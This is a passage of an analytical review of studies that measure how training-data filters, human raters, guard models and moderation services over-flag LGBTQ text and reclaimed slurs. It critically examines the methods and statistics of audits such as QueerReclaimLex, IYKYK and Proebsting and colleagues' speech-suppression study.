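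"Cisgender" is an odd baseline because few people write the word unless gender is already the topic. The researchers matched sentences against gender terms from the database Wikidata, and it isn't clear which terms put a sentence in the cisgender group. They kept 47,031 sentences for the whole comparison, probably too many for a group defined by such a rare word. The cisgender rates are also close to the rates for men (48.5% and 47.3% for Shutterstock's list, 21.5% and 19.4% for Llama Guard). Most likely the baseline is largely ordinary text about people whom nobody describes as transgender, which would mean the audit compares a specific topic with nearly everything else.

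If transgender mentions came from pornographic pages more often than cisgender mentions did, even a fair filter would flag more of them. The web contains a lot of pornography that uses "transgender" as a label, and the audit's published examples include advertisements for escorts and webcam performers, so the sample did contain adult advertising. Such advertising may also explain the audit's most extreme result, for Central America, where Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of mentions and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates this high seem more likely to come from a batch of near-identical adverts than from filters reacting to the word "Guatemalan".

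The researchers could easily settle part of this question by deleting the word "transgender" from each flagged sentence about a "transgender woman" and running the systems again.

### Two students and 500 sentences

The audit's human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that guard models flagged and 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. The annotators, a man and a woman, were linguistics undergraduates interning on the project, and they judged 500 sentences. In one clear mistake, automated systems flagged a sentence, apparently from a film review, that affectionately describes a young lesbian as a "baby dyke" and compares a drag queen to the activist Sylvia Rivera. The annotators would have kept it.

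The percentages are less secure. The team deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed. These are harder than average and probably contain more mistakes, so the rates are not estimates for all flagged text. The two students agreed on 85% of sentences, but both kept most of what they saw, which makes agreement by chance likely. Their kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

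The students also had a different task from the guard models, which classify whether a sentence is unsafe. The students decided whether they would remove it, after considering the harm of both removing and keeping it. This made them quite permissive. For one escort advertisement, they noted that sex workers might feel unrepresented if it were removed. A parent choosing a filter for a homework app would surely disagree, and so might many developers.

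Most importantly, the researchers did not break down the annotators' decisions by identity group. The 88.5% figure suggests that the filters make many mistakes, and the table suggests that some filters flag transgender mentions more often. Neither shows that the filters' mistakes disproportionately affect transgender people. Showing that would require a false positive rate for each group.

### What missing text might do to a model

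The clearest trace of a word list in a finished model is in its vocabulary, the set of pieces into which the model splits text. Google derived T5's vocabulary from C4 after the filter had run. Dodge and colleagues found that T5 therefore has no piece for "sex" and reads the word as "s" followed by "ex". The model can still learn what the two pieces mean together, so the practical damage may be small. Dodge and colleagues also predict that models trained on filtered data will perform poorly on text by and about minorities. The prediction is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it.

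For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. Dolma's toxicity filter wrongly flagged 7.81% of them, and a HateBERT classifier trained further to detect implicit hate wrongly flagged 31.16%. These are false positive rates because people had judged every sentence harmless, but measuring a disparity would require a matching set of other slang. In a separate test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences, Dolma's filter missed 71% of the harmful ones.

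The team then tested whether the toxicity filter's scores could explain gaps in a model's knowledge of queer slang. They measured how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing each slang term. If the filter had caused the gaps, terms with high toxicity scores should have been harder to predict, but the team found no statistically significant effect. The model was, however, worse at predicting terms from sentences that Dolma's quality filter rated low. Veloso and colleagues suspect that quality filters, rather than toxicity filters, remove queer slang from training data.

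The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Sentences that score well for quality resemble standard written English, which is easier for any model to predict, whether or not a filter removed the others. The study also covered only slang. A toxicity filter could keep most slang and still remove news or health pages that contain a listed word.

When the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model further on their slang sentences, it became better at predicting queer slang and less biased on WinoQueer, a test for anti-LGBTQ stereotypes. This is evidence that harmless queer text is useful to a small model. It doesn't show that a filter caused the model's original weakness, because the web may contain little of this slang to begin with.

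Removal can also change the balance of what remains, and not always for the worse. Imagine 1,000 pages that mention lesbians: 500 pornographic, 400 ordinary and 100 hostile. A word list removes 450 of the pornographic pages, 130 of the ordinary ones and only 10 of the hostile ones, because their authors mostly avoid slurs. Of the removed pages, 22% are ordinary, the same share as in Dodge and colleagues' sample. Almost a third of the ordinary pages are gone, but ordinary pages now make up 66% of those that remain, up from 40%, and hostile pages make up 22%, up from 10%. Whether the model ends up with a better or worse picture of lesbians depends on numbers that nobody has published for a real corpus.

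Veloso and colleagues found a hint of such a trade-off. Among models trained on 25 different corpora, those that predicted queer slang better tended to show more anti-LGBTQ bias. The researchers suggest that corpora with more queer vocabulary may also include more text that uses it contemptuously. The correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is a reason to doubt that less filtering would always help.

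The evidence is firmer that filtering affects how well a model recognises abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text before training made models worse at recognising toxicity. A model that has rarely seen a slur in any context may also have trouble telling an attack from a joke between friends, but this is an inference, since the experiment did not examine reclaimed slurs.

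The link to refusals is even more speculative. A model trained on little ordinary text about queer people might more easily learn to treat identity terms as refusal triggers. Detoxification experiments, which alter a trained model and then measure it again, test part of this chain. None of these studies tested the whole chain, though a team with enough computing power could train one model on each of Dodge and colleagues' two versions of C4 and compare their refusals.

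## Human raters and reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are among the hardest things for raters to label. The same sentence can be a joke from a friend or an insult from a stranger, and a rater who sees only the sentence has to guess which.

### How a label becomes a model's behaviour

Suppose a lesbian posts a photo with the caption "Brunch with my favourite dykes", and a company sends the caption to five raters. In this invented workforce, one rater in five would recognise the caption as affectionate and the rest would call it abusive. Companies often settle such disagreements by majority vote. If $p$ is the share of raters who see affection, the chance that at least three of the five do is

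$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p = 0.2$, a fifth of the raters understand the caption, but only about 6% of such captions get a harmless label. Assigning more raters to each caption makes this worse, and with 15 the chance falls to 0.4%. A classifier trained on these labels therefore gets very few examples in which the word is labeled harmless.

Developers can keep some of the raters' disagreement in the training data. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on the share of raters who called a comment toxic. With this method, the brunch caption would have a target score of about 0.8 instead of 1, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.7 would still remove it.

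Raters also see very little context. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) showed annotators the text of posts containing slurs, but not the author's profile picture, followers or replies. Two annotators interpreted the word "bitch" in opposite ways in a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought the tweet was nonsense. Some posts containing the anti-gay slur were about cigarettes, because British and Australian speakers use the same word for them.

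Raters told to "flag slurs" have to flag a reclaimed slur even when they know it is meant affectionately. If they are told to "flag slurs that demean someone", they can judge for themselves whether it does. The first instruction will probably produce more agreement, which can look like better data, but only because it leaves no room for the raters' judgment.

Screening tests can also turn away the raters most likely to recognise a reclaimed slur. Goyal and colleagues required candidates to match the answer key on at least 75% of screening questions, but deliberately left out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying to avoid dictating the answers. A company that included such examples and marked "toxic" as the right answer would be rejecting those raters.

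Preference comparisons carry the same risk. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to shorten the brunch caption, and raters might prefer a reply that warns about offensive language.

### Do queer raters flag less?

An obvious response is to hire queer raters. The evidence is mixed on whether they flag queer text less often than other raters do, as people who suggest hiring them often expect.

Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. Raters in one pool identified as LGBTQ, those in another as African American, and those in a control pool as neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 news comments from the collection that Jigsaw had released earlier. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people, a third mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool, for a total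 of 382,500 ratings.

LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic, with odds about 4.5% higher. If the control raters had called 10% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ raters would have called 10.4% toxic. Their odds were about 10% higher for identity attacks and about 22% higher for threats. African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, though they were more likely to flag identity attacks and less likely to flag insults. Most of these differences are tiny, but with this many ratings even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

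Larger disagreements on individual comments mostly cancel out in the averages. On 12.5% of comments, the LGBTQ and control pools' average ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with 49% of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. All five LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ rater, called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. The early toxicity classifiers made the same kind of mistake as those control raters.

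Other research is mixed on whether LGBTQ people rate content as more toxic than other people do. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 Americans and found that LGBTQ+ respondents had 64% higher odds of rating a random social media comment as toxic, with other factors held constant. But *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that non-LGBTQ raters gave posts about LGBTQ people higher toxicity ratings than LGBTQ raters did.

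Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Goyal and colleagues defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion, whereas Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it mentioned. Raters outside that group had to guess how its members would feel, and may have guessed cautiously. The posts in Suvarna and colleagues' study were also short machine-written statements about minorities, while the survey used real comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. None of the three studies concentrated on reclaimed slurs, so they provide little evidence about the brunch caption.

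Queer raters seem to be neither more lenient nor stricter than other raters in general. They notice some hostility that others miss and recognise some harmless remarks that others find suspicious. Hiring them may not reduce flagging, but it could still improve the labels.

Goyal and colleagues tested this by training one classifier on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a set of short hateful and harmless statements, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control version and 0.664 for Perspective. It was also better at ranking harmless sentences containing "queer" or "homosexual" below toxic sentences about other things, and slightly better for "gay". The control version gave a toxicity score of 0.52, and the LGBTQ version 0.12, to a comment by someone who supported "the LGBT cause" and objected to calling gay marriage a sin.

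On ordinary news comments, the LGBTQ raters' classifier scored 0.869, compared with 0.903 for the control classifier. But ordinary raters had labeled the test comments, so the LGBTQ raters' classifier lost points whenever it reproduced an LGBTQ rater's disagreement with them. The African American raters' classifier did worse than the control on "gay" and "queer", which suggests that belonging to one minority doesn't make someone a good judge of language about another.

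### The QueerReclaimLex experiment

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and picked out uses of slurs that seemed non-derogatory but that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight different slurs, from "queer" to much harsher words, to create the dataset QueerReclaimLex.

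Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the sentences, with two assigned to each. They judged each sentence once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets (an insider) and once assuming the author did not (an outsider). They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful from an insider and 82.4% from an outsider.

Part of this gap comes from the instructions. The definition of harm given to annotators listed nine kinds that counted only when the author was an outsider, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, and just two that counted regardless of the author. An annotator who followed it closely would clear most insiders almost automatically. But the annotators also drew their own distinctions. They were more likely to object when an insider used the slur for someone else, and less likely to object when an outsider quoted a slur or argued against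 its use.

Dorn and colleagues then asked three language models, all long since superseded, to score the same sentences for harm. The models first received the definition without any information about the author. In a later version, the prompt said that an insider had written the post and gave four worked examples with explanations. The paper reports precision (the share of flagged posts that really were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flagged). Together with the 15.5% figure, these imply roughly the following results for insiders' posts:

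| Model | Harmless posts flagged, author unknown | Harmful posts flagged, author unknown | Harmless posts flagged, author stated and examples given | Harmful posts flagged, author stated and examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 97% | 37% | 90% |
| LLaMA 2 | 70% | 90% | 21% | 78% |
| Mistral | 38% | 65% | 11% | 28% |

GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about four in five harmless posts when given no information about the author. This rate overstates how often it would have flagged queer people's ordinary tweets, because the researchers chose posts that another classifier had already misclassified.

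Stating that an insider had written the post reduced false positives for GPT-3.5 and Mistral but not for LLaMA 2. The worked examples helped LLaMA 2 a great deal, but it's hard to say whether the models interpreted the posts any better. A rule that labeled every insider's post harmless would have been right 84.5% of the time, and the examples may just have made the models more likely to follow it. Mistral missed more than half the harmful posts, which fits that explanation.

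The models' scores also depended heavily on which slur filled the blank. Without information about the author, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to the words themselves.

The paper's most quoted finding is weaker. Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on sentences that make it clear the author is an insider, for example by saying "some of us" right after the slur, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less. Cohen (2024) wrote in *Flagged for Being Queer*, an article from the researchers' university, that models were sometimes "right less than 24% of the time". But F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is not the percentage of answers that are right.

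F1 falls when harmful posts are rare, so a low score doesn't mean that a model was usually wrong. The reported recall figures fit a set with only 15 harmful posts among 464. On that basis, the model with an F1 of 0.24 classified about 93% of the posts correctly, mainly because it flagged very few of them. GPT-3.5, without information about the author, wrongly flagged around 60% of the harmless posts in this set, which is very poor but better than its 81% across the whole dataset. The models may therefore have picked up some of the clues that the author was an insider, although the F1 scores seem to show the opposite.

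### An audit of eight models

Chance and Chang tested a wider range of systems, including guard models, on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected for *IYKYK*. The posts are split evenly among those containing the anti-gay slur, the n-word and the word "bitch". Of the 100 posts with the anti-gay slur, 66 came directly from Twitter and 32 from DynaHate, a dataset whose contributors wrote entries to fool hate speech classifiers. At least five annotators from the relevant community judged each post.

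The audit paired four general-purpose models with four moderation systems: GPT-4o with OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama 3.1 with Llama Guard 3, Gemma 2 with ShieldGemma, and a Llama model trained on chatbot conversations with WildGuard. Perspective served as a baseline. The general-purpose models classified each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Most of the moderation systems can't output these labels, so Chance and Chang counted a flag as "derogatory" and no flag as "reclaimed".

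No system agreed well with the annotators. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. Annotators had judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have matched them that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded that accuracy, and only after receiving extra definitions. General-purpose models were not consistently better or worse than moderation systems.

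For the anti-gay slur, agreement was slightly above chance for some model families and slightly below it for others. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, as it did for the other two slurs. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses at a high rate, nearly always under its "hate" category, which covers content that demeans or dehumanises people. A friendly use of a slur does neither, so Llama Guard 3 misapplied its own policy. These two results are the most relevant to over-filtering because the flags could block content. However, WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not tweets.

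Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build systems that detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. The winning English entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms and scored 0.64 on F1 averaged over reclaimed and other posts. Always answering "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48, and a much smaller model that the organisers trained for comparison scored 0.58.

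### What the annotators agreed on

Low agreement with the annotators is weaker evidence against a system when the annotators disagree with each other. Chance and colleagues measured agreement among annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On whether a slur was reclaimed at all, alpha was 0.10 for the anti-gay slur, 0.21 for "bitch" and −0.03 for the n-word. The audited systems also did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word. If the majority vote is close to random, even an excellent system can't match it very often.

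For the reclamation label, the instructions told annotators to suppose that the author was an insider. When the same people judged whether a slur was derogatory without assuming anything about the author, they said yes 58.5% of the time. The general-purpose models' basic prompt didn't mention the author either. A model could therefore have given the annotators' usual answer to the question it received and still been marked wrong, because it was scored against labels that assumed an insider.

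Chance and Chang also treated every post that annotators marked as "neither" kind of reclamation as derogatory, so a post about smoking would count as derogatory even though it insults nobody. The audit is therefore better at showing which systems flag nearly everything than at measuring how well each one recognizes reclaimed slurs.

The systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. For the n-word, nearly every system's kappa was below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. Disagreement among the annotators could explain much of that, but another comparison doesn't depend on their reclamation labels. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, and compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 if annotators imagined an outsider as the author and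 0.42 if they imagined an insider. Perspective gave almost every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40. For the anti-gay slur, the differences were 0.30 and 0.31, so Perspective fitted neither assumption well. Black queer users may encounter these problems with both words.

### Steering a moderator with definitions

Platforms that use language models as moderators can change the policy by editing the prompt, which is much cheaper than collecting new labels. Chance and Chang tested this by giving models definitions of derogatory use and of reclaimed use, which they described as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity. They also told the models to assume that the author was an insider, so any improvement could have come from that assumption instead of the definitions.

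F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and the Llama model trained on chatbot conversations. Gemma 2 corrected more labels than it made wrong for all three slurs. GPT-4o changed fewer of its answers on the anti-gay slur than any other model. Chance and Chang did not try to steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, whose policies they treated as fixed.

ShieldGemma improved most clearly, with F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64. It estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy, and the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimate fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. An operator could have achieved a similar result by raising the cut-off, which would also let more abuse through. Because the estimate fell about twice as much for reclaimed posts, the added sentence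 may have slightly helped the model distinguish them from derogatory ones, but for the n-word the two falls were almost equal.

The definitions had a more obvious effect on the models' explanations. Explanations for calling the anti-gay slur reclaimed had often contained words such as "lgbtq" and "relationships", but with the definitions in the prompt, explanations for all three slurs often used "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". The models repeated the definitions whichever answer they gave. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic words even in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*.

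Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The vocabulary evidence supports this, but changes in wording and changes in F1 have no common scale, and ShieldGemma's gain was not small. The moderator's explanations are therefore a poor way for an operator to judge a new policy, because they can start to sound much better informed while the decisions stay the same.

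### One post, two authors

One QueerReclaimLex template comes from someone who had been to a drag event on six of the previous seven days. It ends with "none of you [slur]s talk to me I need a BREAK".

If a drag performer wrote this, she is joking. She is tired after a week with her friends, and the slur is part of how they talk. If the author is a security guard who dislikes the people at the venue where he works, it is an insult to all of them, though he too has been to six drag events and needs a break. A system that sees only the text and gives the same answer every time must be wrong about one of these authors.

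It can still choose which mistake to risk. Let $q$ be the probability that the author is an insider. Using Dorn and colleagues' averages for the whole dataset, the chance that the post is harmful is

$$0.155q + 0.824(1 - q)$$

This falls below 50% once $q$ exceeds about 0.48. A platform that removes posts that are more likely than not to be harmful should leave this one up if it thinks the author has about a 50% chance of being an insider. A platform that wants to be 80% sure before removing anything should leave it up unless $q$ is below about 0.04. The averages may not apply to this post, but the calculation shows that a platform's tolerance for mistakes can matter as much as its guess about the author.

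In the *MultiPRIDE* competition, teams working in Italian and Spanish could also use the authors' profile biographies to make that guess. More than half the systems entered both with and without biographies did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03, although Ferrando and colleagues had expected the biographies to help. Many biographies contained phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid". One team trained a model to estimate from tweets and biographies whether an author was LGBTQ, and it scored below the organisers' simple baseline in both languages.

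Chance and colleagues oppose predicting the identities of people who post to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. A platform's database of users it believes to be gay could do far more harm than deleting a joke, especially in a country that prosecutes gay people.

Annotators may also disagree about a post even if they know who wrote it. When Chance and colleagues told annotators to assume that an insider had used the anti-gay slur, the annotators' agreement on whether to report the post was still only 0.17. A queer person also isn't necessarily an insider for every slur. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, seeing it as belonging more to cisgender gay men.

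## Moderation services placed around generative AI

Most text that passes through a moderation service contains no slurs. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran more than half a million texts through five services to find out how the services treat ordinary writing about different groups. Their main concern was fiction. A social media company can ask a human moderator to check a flagged post, but a filter around a chatbot has to act before the user sees the reply, so a screenwriter never sees a scene that the filter wrongly blocks.

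The team tested OpenAI's and Google's moderation APIs, Perspective, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, and an early version of the guard model Llama Guard. They gave Claude a short moderation prompt published by Anthropic, with instructions to block hate speech, explicit sexual content, conspiracy theories and a few other things, and to allow most of the rest.

Four of the seven datasets, with 543,859 texts in total, came from earlier research on online comments and posts. Most of these texts were news comments that Jigsaw had released. The other three datasets, with 23,722 texts, were closer to what people write with generative AI. OpenAI had published one of them for testing moderation, and the team compiled the other two from film plots and television synopses.

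Paying raters to label thousands of plots would have been expensive, so the team used age ratings. In the main analysis, a summary counted as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or the television episode had an equivalent rating. AI companies generally require users to be at least 13, so a chatbot should be able to produce such a summary for anyone allowed to use it. Age ratings can show which summaries were wrongly flagged, but not which ones should have been flagged and weren't, because the summary of an R-rated film may itself be mild.

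A service that labels the summary of a PG-13 thriller "violence" because someone is murdered in it has arguably described it correctly. An operator makes a mistake by using that label to block the text.

### The speech suppression ratio

The team sorted texts into nine groups: men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBTQ and disabled people. A text could belong to several groups or none. For each group they calculated a speech suppression ratio, which is the group's false positive rate divided by the rate for the whole dataset:

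$$\frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable and about the group})}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

OpenAI's service, for example, wrongly flagged about 20% of the acceptable text in the four older datasets and about 27% of the acceptable LGBTQ text, a ratio of 1.35.

Perspective and Google return scores instead of flags, so the team took each acceptable text's highest score in any category and divided the group's median by the median for all acceptable text.

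Each ratio compares a group with the whole dataset, which includes many texts that mention no group. Services flag those texts less often, so men and women can both have ratios above 1. A ratio above 1 for LGBTQ text therefore doesn't show that a service treats gay people worse than straight people unless it is compared with the ratio for straight text.

| System | LGBTQ text, older datasets | Straight text, older datasets | LGBTQ text, generative-AI datasets | Straight text, generative-AI datasets |
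|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 1.42 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Claude (flags) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| Perspective (scores) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Google (scores) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.82 |

On the older datasets, all five systems had a higher ratio for LGBTQ text than for straight text, although Google's two ratios were nearly equal. In the generative-AI results, OpenAI's service flagged straight text more often, and only Claude and Google flagged LGBTQ text more often by a margin clearly larger than chance.

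OpenAI's service returns both scores and flags, and they give opposite results. Its LGBTQ ratio on the older datasets was 1.35 measured by flags but 0.68 measured by scores. A typical acceptable comment about LGBTQ people scored lower than a typical acceptable comment overall, but a larger share of the comments about LGBTQ people scored high enough to be flagged. The flags are therefore the better guide, for the same reason that average scores were a poor one in the drag queen study.

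### What the regression adds

Comments about LGBTQ people may differ from others in length or mention religion more often. Proebsting and colleagues therefore ran a regression for each system, using only acceptable texts. Each regression estimated the effect of each group tag while holding constant the other tags, the text's length, the type of dataset and the presence of slurs or slang.

For LGBTQ text the coefficient was 0.69 for Llama Guard and 0.51 for OpenAI's flags. For Claude it was 0.01, which is not statistically significant. These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so Llama Guard's means that the odds of a wrong flag were multiplied by

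$$e^{0.69} \approx 2.0$$

If a service wrongly flags 20% of acceptable text, the odds of a flag are 1 to 4. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 4, or a flag rate of 33%. OpenAI's coefficient multiplies the odds by about 1.67, which would raise a 20% rate to 29%, or a 3% rate to about 5%.

The other two systems return scores between 0 and 1, so their coefficients are differences in score. LGBTQ text scored 0.14 higher on Perspective and 0.03 lower on Google's service.

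Claude's coefficient for straight text was −0.52, so the odds of a wrong flag were about 1.7 times as high for LGBTQ text as for straight text, even though its LGBTQ result looks like equal treatment. The LGBTQ coefficient was higher than the straight one in all five systems. I would put more weight on this comparison than on the individual coefficients, because straight text also names a sexual orientation, which makes it a closer match for LGBTQ text than text about nobody in particular.

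Text about non-Christian religions fared worse than LGBTQ text, with much higher coefficients of 1.69 for Llama Guard, 1.33 for Claude and 1.12 for OpenAI's flags.

Google's slightly negative result is hard to interpret because some of its service's sixteen categories are just topics, such as "Health", "Finance" and "Religion & belief". An article about a mosque should get a high score for religion, but the audit used the highest score in any category and so counted this as suppression. Texts on these topics therefore raise the average that LGBTQ text is compared with.

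It is also unclear how harmless the "acceptable" comments were. For each system, the researchers read 50 wrongly flagged texts from the older datasets. Of OpenAI's 50, 42 were political and 23 expressed bias against some group. Of Llama Guard's 50, 18 expressed bias. In one comment that raters had passed, the commenter asked sarcastically whether terrorists or Islam should be blamed for attacks on civilians. A service that flags this may just be stricter than the raters. If news comments about gay people are more often borderline than comments on other subjects, a strict service would flag more of them even if it didn't react to the word "gay". The regression can't rule this out.

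### Why words for straight people were flagged too

One of the seven datasets, Dixon and colleagues' sentence templates, avoids this problem. On these templates, the ratio for OpenAI's flags was 3.59 for LGBTQ terms, 1.83 for straight terms, 0.1 for non-Christian terms and zero for the other six groups.

The ratio of 3.59 comes from 79 wrong flags on about 7,400 harmless phrases with LGBTQ terms, or 1.1%, compared with about 0.3% for all harmless phrases. By the same arithmetic, the ratio for straight terms comes from about eight wrong flags on 1,514 phrases. A few more or fewer flags would change that ratio a lot, so the gap between LGBTQ and straight terms is uncertain. The contrast with other groups is much firmer, because at the overall rate OpenAI's service would have wrongly flagged about 29 of the harmless phrases naming non-white groups, and it flagged none.

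The most likely explanation is that the service treats mentions of sexual orientation as sexual content. Three of the systems (OpenAI's, Google's and Llama Guard) report which category a text falls into, and across the audit's datasets they marked text about LGBTQ or straight people as sexual more often than other text. Proebsting and colleagues don't report category results separately for the templates, so this remains an inference for the 79 phrases. But it would explain why "heterosexual" and "straight" were flagged when "Muslim" and "Black" rarely were.

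Part of the effect would then come from naming any sexual orientation. Queer people would still be the most affected, as with C4's word list.

OpenAI had trained the service on similar templates, which probably explains the zeros. Such training may keep a classifier from flagging identity terms as hateful but not from flagging "lesbian" as sexual.

The confusion can't explain everything, because Perspective also gave these terms high scores, and the audit used it only to measure toxicity. Its median score for harmless phrases with LGBTQ terms was 3.6 times the overall median, compared with 2.92 times for disability terms and 2.28 times for straight terms. The older association between identity terms and abuse seems a more likely explanation for these scores.

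Llama Guard had the highest regression coefficient for LGBTQ text of the three flag-based systems, yet its ratio for LGBTQ templates was only 0.89. Its ratio for straight terms was lower still, at 0.41. In real comments, it was probably reacting less to the identity terms themselves than to what people wrote around them.

Anyone writing about gay people would have been far better off with OpenAI's service, even though its ratio was 3.59 and Llama Guard's was 0.89. Llama Guard's published counts imply that it wrongly flagged around 28% of all harmless template phrases, and so about a quarter of those with LGBTQ terms. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 1%. The researchers had a good reason to choose a ratio, since it reveals disparities even when the rates are small, but it should always be reported with the rates.

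### Films and television

All three flag-based systems made fewer mistakes on the generative-AI datasets. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of acceptable text, Llama Guard 6% and Claude 8%. With OpenAI's service, LGBTQ text had the second-lowest ratio of the nine groups, at 1.64, compared with 5.05 for men, 4.35 for non-Christian religions and 2.95 for both women and non-white people. Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable text about men.

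It would be strange if these services had a particular dislike of stories about men. The explanation is probably the choice of films. To find films about men, the team used Wikipedia categories such as films about brothers, kings and princes, and stories about kings tend to involve a lot of killing. When the researchers read 50 wrongly flagged texts per system, violence was the most common theme they identified. (Most of Llama Guard's mistakes fitted none of their themes. It flagged a synopsis in which a nanny is arrested for taking three ducklings from a park.)

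The same problem affects the comparison between LGBTQ and straight films. The team took the LGBTQ films from Wikipedia's category of LGBT-related films, which can include war films, thrillers and documentaries. The straight films were American romantic comedies that didn't appear in any LGBTQ category. Romantic comedies rarely feature a murder, so Claude's higher ratio for LGBTQ text may reflect genre rather than sexuality. A better test would compare gay romantic comedies with straight ones.

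Some of the ratios for single datasets are also based on very few texts. When the team counted only films rated G or PG as acceptable, the LGBTQ ratio for OpenAI's service was 2.43, based on one wrongly flagged plot. The highest ratio in the audit, 78 for short synopses of television episodes about Christianity, also came from a single text. The audit's evidence is therefore weakest on creative writing, the subject that motivated it.

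Companies have since replaced much of what the audit tested. The audited version of Llama Guard had six policy categories, and Llama Guard 3 has fourteen. The eleven OpenAI categories in the audit appear to belong to the service that preceded Omni-Moderation, which Chance and Chang tested on reclaimed slurs. Anthropic has released newer Claude models, and Perspective closes at the end of 2026. The results are evidence of how such systems can fail, but the current rates may be quite different.

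### Swapping "gay" for "straight"

The difference between two scores also measures this problem. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 to five commercial services: OpenAI's, Google's, Jigsaw's, Amazon Comprehend and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator.

One experiment measured how the score changed when a minority identity term was replaced with a majority one. For example, "Being gay is great" became "Being straight is great". The test sentences came from Dixon and colleagues' templates and from real posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset.

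The bias was strongest for LGBTQ terms, and it appeared in every service and both sets of text. The word "gay" raised scores the most, by an average of 0.24 over its replacement, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". An increase of 0.24 would take a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a cut-off of 0.5. By contrast, terms for Latino people usually scored lower than the matching terms for white people.

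"Straight" is an awkward counterpart for "gay" because it has many everyday meanings, as in "straight line" or "straight answer", so a classifier will have seen it in much harmless text. Some of the measured bias may come from these other uses. The team also replaced "trans" with "straight", although the natural counterpart is "cisgender". "Homosexual" and "heterosexual", which the team also used, are a fairer pair.

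Hartmann and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five and the ratio of 3.59 can both be true, because a service that wrongly flags 1.1% of LGBTQ phrases and 0.3% of all phrases has a large ratio but a very small difference. The two teams also used different categories. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues selected those that best matched each dataset's labels, which mostly concerned hate and toxicity. If this left out OpenAI's sexual categories, the experiment would have missed any confusion between sexual orientation and sexual content.

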